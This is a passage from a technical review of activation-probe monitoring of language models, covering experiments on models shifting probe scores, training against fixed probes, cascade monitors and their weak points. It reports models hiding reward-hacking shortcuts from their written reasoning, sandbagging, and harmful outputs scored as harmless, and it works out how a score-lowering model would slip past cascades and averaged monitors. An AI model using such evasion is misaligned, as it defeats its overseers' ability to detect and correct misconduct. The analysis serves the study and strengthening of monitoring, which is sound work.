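Aoki and colleagues had found little control, but they hadn't shown that the earlier models succeeded by choosing the right words. Baldelli and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They tested ten open models (9 to 32 billion parameters) on 42 readouts, which are ways of turning activations into a score. Only six were probes for a concept such as truthfulness. The rest measured things like how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next, so that a model couldn't easily guess which words would score well.

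In the first experiment, one model wrote sentences, a "subject" model read them, and the writer saw scores computed from the subject's activations. The experiment used five models in every combination of writer and subject, including each model paired with itself. If access to its own activations helped a model, it should have moved its own scores more than another equally skilled model could.

After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where typical sentences span about 100 points. The other three models moved theirs by at most one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had apparently learned from the conversation which sentences scored well, as Aoki and colleagues suspected.

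In the second experiment, the researchers entered the same sentence as the model's reply at each of 30 turns, so the model had no control over the wording. They measured the gap between sessions where the model was told to raise the score and sessions where it was told to lower it, after subtracting the changes that occurred with random scores.

| Model | Gap at the last turn |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 points |
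| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 points |
| Seven other models | Within 0.2 points of zero |

For the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted to the end. It was the same whether or not the instructions explained what the score measured. Readouts taken a third of the way through the models' layers barely moved, and most of the effect appeared two thirds of the way through.

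These gaps are evidence that a few models can change how they process a fixed sentence, but they don't show that the models can hide from a safety monitor. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with monitors for deception, false statements, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a gap in the right direction, of about one point. Its scores rose under both instructions, but more when it was told to raise them.

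Three other models had gaps of up to one point in the wrong direction. This happened mostly when the instructions named what the monitor detected, perhaps because naming a concept makes the model represent it more strongly.

When the models reasoned in writing before each fixed reply, the results became much noisier, with confidence intervals several points wide. The gap for Qwen3.5-27B reached 5 points in the early turns but was negative from the seventh turn on. These shifts would partly cancel in a sum over the whole session.

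One reason for caution is that the deception monitors were weak, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.82. A model that can't lower a weak probe's score might still be able to lower a better probe's score, because that score follows the model's deception more closely.

### What such a shift would do to a long sum

The largest gap with fixed sentences, 1.8 points, is about 0.08 standard deviations if the readouts follow a bell curve. Baldelli and colleagues scaled each readout so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences were 100 points apart. In a bell curve, these percentiles are 4.65 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 21.5 points.

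This figure describes the average score of a sentence, which usually varies less than the score of a single token. If token scores were independent, the average of a 15-token sentence would vary about a quarter as much as one token's score, and the shift would be about 0.02 on the scale of single tokens. If the scores in a sentence rose and fell together, the shift would be closer to 0.08. The figure is also the whole gap between the instructions to raise and to lower scores, so if both contributed equally, a model trying to lower its scores would achieve only half of that gap.

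The table shows how different shifts would change the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. As in the running example, harm raises each token score by 0.1. The rates apply to a model that lowers its scores only when it does harm.

| Shift per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens, baseline offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Over 99.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.02 | 58% | Over 99.9% | 6.3% |
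| 0.04 | 33% | Over 99.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 37% | 1.7% |

A steady shift of 0.08 per token would cancel 800 of the 1,000 units of evidence in a transcript of 10,000 tokens. The monitor could still detect the remaining 200, but it would need 25 times as many tokens to reach the original separation, and the extra tokens wouldn't help if there were a baseline offset.

The same shift would hardly affect a monitor that detects strong, concentrated signals. If a dangerous passage of 100 tokens raises each token's score by 3, lowering every score by 0.08 reduces the total only from 300 to 292. So the shift is mainly a problem for monitors that rely on very weak signals over a long text.

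For now, the table describes a hypothetical model. The 1.8-point gap is an average over readouts mostly unrelated to safety, and no model lowered its scores on the safety monitors when instructed to.

Models shifted their scores far more by choosing their words than by trying to control their activations while the words were fixed. Gemma's 24-point shift was about 1.1 standard deviations, and it apparently needed no special access to its activations to move the scores that far. But the sentences in that experiment had no purpose except to score well. A model that has to mislead a user or sabotage a program has much less freedom in what it writes, and it normally wouldn't see the monitor's score after every sentence.

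### Scores drift during a session

The safety monitors' scores drifted much more on their own than any model managed to shift them. Over a session, the score for the same sentence changed by tens of points on a 0–100 scale, whether the model saw real scores or random ones. Aoki and colleagues saw a similar pattern with middle-layer sentiment probes, whose average output rose over 50 turns under all three kinds of feedback. Baldelli and colleagues attribute the drift to a known weakness of such monitors, which depend on patterns in the text and become less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

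Few conversations repeat one sentence dozens of times, so ordinary transcripts may drift less. But even a small drift matters when scores are added up over many tokens. Suppose that harmless scores average 0 at the start of a transcript and rise steadily to 0.2 by token 10,000. In the running example, the log-likelihood ratio of a harmless token becomes positive on average once the mean score passes 0.05, which happens after 2,500 tokens. A CUSUM monitor would then gain about 56 units by the end, well above its alarm threshold of 8.4, so it would flag nearly every harmless transcript of that length.

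Drift also weakens one possible fix for baseline offsets, using the early part of a transcript as the baseline for the rest. If scores rise over time, an honest agent will look more deceptive at the end than at the beginning, and if they fall, the drift can hide real harm. A developer can check for drift by plotting the average score of long harmless transcripts against token position.

### Telling a model what to think about

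Other experiments give the model no feedback and only tell it what to think about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several generations of Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched a direction for that word.

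All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. For Claude Opus 4.1, the results were very similar when the prompt offered a reward for thinking about the word instead of giving an order. A monitored model with a reason to change its activations might therefore do so without a direct command.

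*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences with instructions about ten simple concepts, such as bread. All the models could strengthen a concept in their activations, many by more than five standard deviations. Most could also adjust its strength when told to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4.

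Weakening a concept was much harder. Most models only reduced it to about its level when nobody mentioned it. The main exception was Gemma 4 31B, which pushed it 1.45 standard deviations lower at the layer where the effect was strongest. No model could restrict the change to a particular layer, and control over its timing was imprecise.

More capable models were not consistently better at controlling their activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an older, fairly small model, had the highest overall score, and newer models scored lower than older ones in most families. But when Kowalski and colleagues tested two Olmo models at different stages of training, they found that control increased during ordinary training, which was not designed to improve it.

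The researchers then applied linear probes to nine of the models, set to flag 1% of sentences copied without any instruction. The probes detected nearly every case in which a model was told to think about the concept, except in the two newest model families. When a model was told not to think about it, the probes detected only 5% to 21% of cases. Three other kinds of monitor also mostly missed the concept. One of them, which describes activations in words, never named the concept in 500 such cases.

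A detection rate of 5% to 21% per sentence is low but still above the 1% false-alarm rate, so some of the signal remained. If the probe's scores follow a bell curve, these rates correspond to a separation of about 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations per sentence. If the sentences are also independent and there is no baseline offset, a monitor that combined 25 of them would reach a separation of at least 3.4 and detect at least 86% of cases. This estimate is rough because the researchers read each concept at the layer where it was easiest to detect. It suggests that a model can evade a monitor that judges one sentence at a time and still leave enough evidence for a monitor that combines many sentences.

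Copying a sentence also makes suppression unusually easy, because the model doesn't need the concept of bread to do the task. A model that lies may have to keep track of both the truth and the lie.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to write about a topic without mentioning a related concept, for example, to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The models left the concept out of their answers, but linear probes could still read it from the activations.

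The instruction may cause part of this effect because it brings up the concept the model has to avoid. However, the concept also remained readable when the instruction described it without naming it. It seems easier for a model to avoid an irrelevant concept than to remove one that its task requires.

Kowalski and colleagues used a harder task only when testing whether a model could strengthen a concept. Gemma 3 27B could still strengthen the concept while factoring polynomials, with no loss of accuracy, but the effect weakened as the problems got harder. They also point out that their concepts were simple and harmless, and that deception may be represented in a more distributed way and so be harder to control. A monitor that read the transcript would also immediately detect an instruction to hide a thought.

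### Training against a probe

Because training changes a model's weights, it isn't limited to what the model can work out during one conversation. Fine-tuning has produced models whose activations mislead probes, including probes not used in the training.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examined using probes as a training signal to make models safer. The experiments on harmful requests used a version of Llama 3 8B that had been modified to stop refusing requests, and Mistral 7B, which never had safeguards. The experiments on honesty used Qwen3-14B, which reasons before answering.

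At each step, the model wrote responses and a probe scored every token. The probe was set up so that a positive score z indicated harm or dishonesty. The training penalty for each token was

max(0, 1 + z)

so a token with a score of 0.5 added a penalty of 1.5, and one with a score of −1 or lower added none. A second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 nonlinear ones, and also tried intermediate designs.

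The most important choice was whether to keep the probe fixed. With a fixed probe, the penalty in the harmfulness experiments fell to zero because the activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average harmfulness on 100 test requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the other version, the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model by running the same labelled examples through the current model. The probe could then follow the property as the model's representation of it moved. Harmful answers became much less common, while the models' general abilities stayed close to their original level.

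Honesty also improved on 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its own beliefs. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The researchers used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

They then fitted new linear probes to the trained models to see whether the property was still readable. The table gives the best-layer AUROC for models trained with updated probes.

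| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training with one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training with 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes worked almost as well as before, so training with updated probes had not hidden the property. New probes could also detect harmfulness after training with a fixed probe, so only the fixed probe had failed.

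A fixed probe that has been used as a training target misleads a monitor that adds up its scores. When the penalty is zero, every token in a response scores −1 or lower, so a 1,000-token response totals at most −1,000 even if it is harmful. A longer response would have an even lower total, and the monitor would rate it as less suspicious.

The good results with updated probes have limits. The trained models rarely refused harmful requests openly. Llama responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Many other responses were garbled text, especially from Mistral. The models resisted two standard jailbreak methods well, but the researchers didn't design attacks against this kind of training, and they acknowledge that such attacks have defeated similar defences.

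The evidence about monitoring is also limited. The main test measured whether new probes could classify labelled text from the same sources as their training examples, which is easier than catching the model's own misconduct in a new situation. The test also used AUROC rather than the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. That detection rate can fall much more than AUROC, as it did for the old probe on the updated Gemma-3.

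Researchers disagree about whether developers should train models on activation monitors. Kowalski and colleagues advise against it, because the training could hide a model's ability to control its activations instead of removing that ability. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a complete ban, but leaves open whether they would hold under stronger training. The results do support the rule that a developer shouldn't rely on a fixed probe as a monitor after using it as a training target.

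### A parallel in written reasoning

Something similar happened at Google, with text instead of activations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to this reasoning.

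According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

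In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, discussion of shortcuts stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts in the other run. Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

As with the fixed probes, training removed the sign the developers were monitoring but not the behaviour. Here, though, an activation monitor might detect the shortcut, because a model can leave it out of its written reasoning and still represent it in its activations. Google's figures don't include a test of this.

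### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tested a model that was trying to complete a long harmful task while keeping its running total score low. The feedback experiments used fixed sentences or single sentences written to score well, and their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Lindsey tested Anthropic's most capable models of the time, but only on copying sentences. The probe-training study used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

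Long agent tasks could make it harder or easier for a model to control its activations. An agent has to read files, plan and use tools at the same time, and the polynomial experiment suggests that difficult work weakens control. But an agent has far more freedom to choose its words than a model repeating one sentence. It can also spread harm over many steps, so a shift too small to matter in one sentence could cancel much of the evidence.

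A first test could use existing transcripts in which an agent sabotages a task. Researchers would run the same 10,000 tokens through a model with instructions to raise its monitor scores, lower them, or do neither, and measure the difference at every token. Because the transcript is identical in each run, the effects of topic and format would cancel out, and researchers could see whether a shift lasts, fades or changes direction.

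Researchers would then need to let the model carry out the task itself, and record its total score and whether the sabotage succeeded. The results would provide an estimate of the smallest gap a model can maintain, which the worst-case guarantees depend on. No published experiment appears to have measured this gap.

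## What makes such a monitor harder to evade?

A probe is harder to evade when a second monitor that makes different mistakes checks the same transcripts. Google and Anthropic found that a probe and a language model together can match a language model alone, at a small fraction of the cost. But both companies tested their systems against people seeking dangerous help, and some designs that work well against users would do badly against a model that can lower its own scores.

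### A cheap probe and an expensive reviewer

In a cascade, a probe scores every transcript and passes only the unclear or suspicious ones to a slower monitor, usually a language model. The probe in Google's cascade has two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags prompts that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. This gives borderline prompts a better monitor and saves compute, because most prompts are not borderline.

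Kramár and colleagues measured each monitor's error as a weighted average of false alarms and misses across nine test sets, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. A cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence that a cascade saves money is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Sending more prompts to the language model reduced the error up to a point, then increased it.

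The cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs while the model is still writing. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the language model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about 40 times less compute than an earlier version in which a language model checked every exchange.

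The researchers also offered bounties to people who could defeat the system. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attack got such answers to more than five of the questions.

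One serious flaw in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate for any system in the paper, but one flaw is too few to rank the systems. Attackers found five such flaws in 569,000 attempts against an earlier cascade without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one flaw about half the time. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the program later found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

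Google's results are less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. On attacks newly generated for the test, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. These results differ from Anthropic's partly because Google counted every request that got through, while Anthropic's attackers needed one method that worked on many questions. Requests for help with cyberattacks are also harder to classify because they resemble legitimate security work.

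### What happens if the model lowers its scores

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither company tested a model that evades probes. A cascade is vulnerable to such a model because the reviewer sees only what the probe passes on.

Suppose a probe sends a reviewer 5% of harmless transcripts and 90% of harmful ones, and the reviewer flags 1% of the harmless transcripts it reads and 90% of the harmful ones. The cascade detects 81% of harmful transcripts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If a model makes its harmful transcripts score like harmless ones, the reviewer reads only 5% of them, and the detection rate falls to 4.5%. A perfect reviewer would raise that only to 5%. If the model pushed its scores even lower, its harmful transcripts would avoid review altogether.

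A developer can prevent this by also sending a random 5% of all transcripts to the reviewer. The model then can't push the detection rate below 4.5% per transcript by changing its activations. If it misbehaves in 20 transcripts, the chance of catching at least one is about 60%, assuming the reviewer's errors are independent. Random review nearly doubles the amount of reviewing in this example and raises the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

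Some cascades use activations at every stage. The cascade in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds more complex terms only while the verdict is uncertain. These terms multiply activation values together, first in pairs and then in larger groups, so they can pick up combinations that a linear probe misses. In tests on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters, the cascade performed about as well as the full set of terms and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe.

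This improves a probe with little extra compute, but it gives little protection against a model that can control its activations. If the linear probe gives a transcript a high-confidence harmless score, the check ends before the stronger terms run. Oldfield and colleagues also average the activations over the whole prompt, so the signal from a short harmful passage in a long transcript would still be diluted.

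### Monitors that make different mistakes

A second monitor helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each separate harmful from harmless transcripts by 2 standard deviations, which gives either of them a detection rate of 37% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The developer averages their scores. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

separation of the average = 2 × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

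| Correlation between errors | Separation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 39% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 37% |

When two monitors' scores are averaged, their errors partly cancel if they are independent, just as independent token scores do. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, adding the second monitor gains only two percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that probes and text monitors differ. On attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute. They chose the combination weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which probably inflates the result a little,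 but equal weights did nearly as well. In Google's tests, the selected probe missed 2.4% of published jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but the probe missed more of the newly generated attacks than Flash did.

Averaging is a good choice when both monitors work, but risky if the model can control one of them. The next table continues the example with independent errors and compares averaging with a rule that raises an alarm if either monitor's score is high. Under this rule, each monitor is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to keep the total at 1%.

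| What the model does | Text monitor alone | Average of both | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 69% | 49% |
| Removes the probe's signal | 37% | 18% | 29% |
| Reverses the probe's signal | 37% | 1% | 28% |

If the model removes the probe's signal, the average detects fewer cases than the text monitor alone, because the probe adds only noise. If the model makes harmful transcripts score as far below harmless ones on the probe as they used to score above them, the two monitors' signals cancel completely. This is a real possibility, since models trained against a fixed probe gave harmful answers with scores on the harmless side. A developer who is mainly worried about the model evading the monitors should therefore let each one raise an alarm independently, even though this detects fewer cases when nobody is evading the probe.

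Two monitors can also share errors because they depend on the same model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude judges each conversation right after responding. Following a short instruction, Claude assesses whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

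In self-assessment, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse by users that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But it would be a much weaker check on Claude's own conduct, because a model that deceived a user could also give a deceptive assessment.

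### Can activations add anything to the text?

In theory, a probe can't improve on a perfect reader of the text. A model computes its activations from the text it processes, so anyone with that text and the model's weights could calculate every activation. Gao writes this as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is whether the transcript is harmful, A is the activations and O is everything a text monitor can observe. The formula means that for someone who already has O, learning A gives no further information about Y. A reader with unlimited computing power could apply any probe to activations it had calculated itself, and so could always do at least as well as the probe.

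Real text monitors are far from this ideal. A small classifier can't repeat the calculations of a much larger model, but a probe can read their results directly from the model's activations. This would explain why adding activations to text features improved detection in two of Gao's tests. Anthropic's linear probe nearly matched the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and outperformed a classifier about a third that size, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

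The argument also assumes that the text monitor has access to everything the model saw. If the monitor can't read the model's hidden instructions or written reasoning, the activations may contain information that is missing from the monitor's text. This may explain some of the advantage that FAR.AI's probes had over language models in its sabotage tests, where the language models were given only the agent's actions.

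Gao cautions that such gains prove only that a particular text monitor missed something. They don't prove that the activations reveal a hidden intention, and a better text monitor might close the gap. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied sandbagging, deception probes at first performed well while a text monitor got worse as the tasks became harder. The probes then did worse on larger models, harder tasks and models trained to sandbag, according to *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*. The article, written by an interpretability researcher, describes it as an open question whether activations can catch failures that existing monitors miss.

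The case for reading activations gets stronger as models write down less of their thinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even a perfect reader could reconstruct the unwritten steps only by repeating the model's calculations.

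### Refitting the probe

There is strong evidence that refitting a probe after each model update corrects for shifts in the model's activations. In the Gemma-3 comparison, a new probe detected more than four times as many harmful requests as the old one. New probes could also detect harmfulness in models that had learned to evade a fixed probe.

The developer has to set a new threshold with each update, and each one could get the false-alarm rate wrong. Gao notes that a guarantee for one threshold does not cover a series of redeployments. If a developer is 95% confident in each of 20 thresholds, the chance that at least one exceeds its false-alarm limit can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident that all 20 stay within a 1% limit, the developer needs 597 independent harmless transcripts per update instead of 299. Running the old probe alongside the new one can double the false-alarm rate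 unless the developer makes both thresholds stricter.

A refitted probe also learns only from its labelled examples. A model might process those examples normally and suppress the signal only during its own misconduct. The new probe would then look accurate in testing but miss that misconduct. To check for this, the developer needs examples of the updated model misbehaving while it has a reason to avoid detection, and these are hard to get.

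### Subtracting a matched baseline

Subtracting the average score of matched controls reduces the baseline offset, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much this would improve a deception probe on real agent transcripts.

Poor matches can cause false alarms. Suppose the offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the transcripts are so long that token noise no longer matters. A threshold of 0.233 on the mean score then flags 1% of harmless transcripts. If the developer subtracts the score of one unrelated transcript, the standard deviation grows to 0.141, and the same threshold flags 5%. The developer should therefore calibrate the threshold after subtracting the controls, using the same number and kind of controls as in operation.

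Even well-matched controls become outdated when the service changes. A new tool or type of customer can raise the scores of harmless transcripts in ways the stored controls don't reflect. Fresh controls solve this, but if they come from the monitored model's recent work, someone has to make sure they are harmless. Otherwise the developer could subtract the signal the monitor is meant to detect.

### Pooling transcripts from one model

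Pooling can reveal a tendency that is too weak to see in any one transcript, as in the earlier example with 25 conversations, but it also magnifies any harmless shift that the transcripts share. Suppose the offset again has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a harmless update raises the score of every transcript by 0.02. This hardly matters in a single transcript. In a pool of 25, the shift is as large as the standard error and raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 9%. In a pool of 10,000, it is 20 standard errors, so the monitor would almost certainly flag an honest model. The shift acts as a baseline offset for the whole model version, so adding more transcripts from that version can't remove it.

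Misconduct is also likely to be rare, which makes the problem worse. If harm raises a transcript's mean score by 0.1 but a model misbehaves in 1% of its transcripts, the average over all of them rises by 0.001. The developer would need about 100,000 transcripts to detect that rise 80% of the time, and would have to know the harmless average to well within 0.001. For rare misconduct, it seems better to send the highest-scoring transcripts to a reviewer and count how many are harmful.

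Companies already look for patterns across conversations to catch misuse by users. Anthropic is testing a system that helps business customers find misuse spread over many requests, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). The system is for customers who don't let Anthropic keep their data, and it leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud. Such storage arrangements matter because a developer can pool transcripts only if someone has stored them.

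A monitor for the model's own conduct would group transcripts by model version rather than by user. If a developer instead tests 1,000 users' traffic separately every week, each at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will wrongly flag about ten users a week. One test per model version produces far fewer false alarms, but each could lead the developer to withdraw a model needlessly.

### What companies run today

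Google's probes in Gemini monitor what users send rather than what the model does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a model acting on its own, because it describes a cascade that monitors the company's own agents. Activation probes form the lowest layer and, according to the *Rogue AI agents* article, check every token the model generates. The higher layers are, in order, a language model that reviews suspicious cases, an agent that investigates further, an automated investigation, and human staff. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

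The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a higher reward. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when this happens and proposes using probes to catch it in real time. This work is more relevant to deceptive models than tests on harmful requests are, but the signal found in ordinary cheating might be weaker in a model with a reason to hide it.

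AISI studies how well people can oversee advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools now feed monitors the company runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgment doesn't directly concern probes that score each token, but it fits Kowalski and colleagues' finding that one such tool missed concepts a model had been told not to think about.
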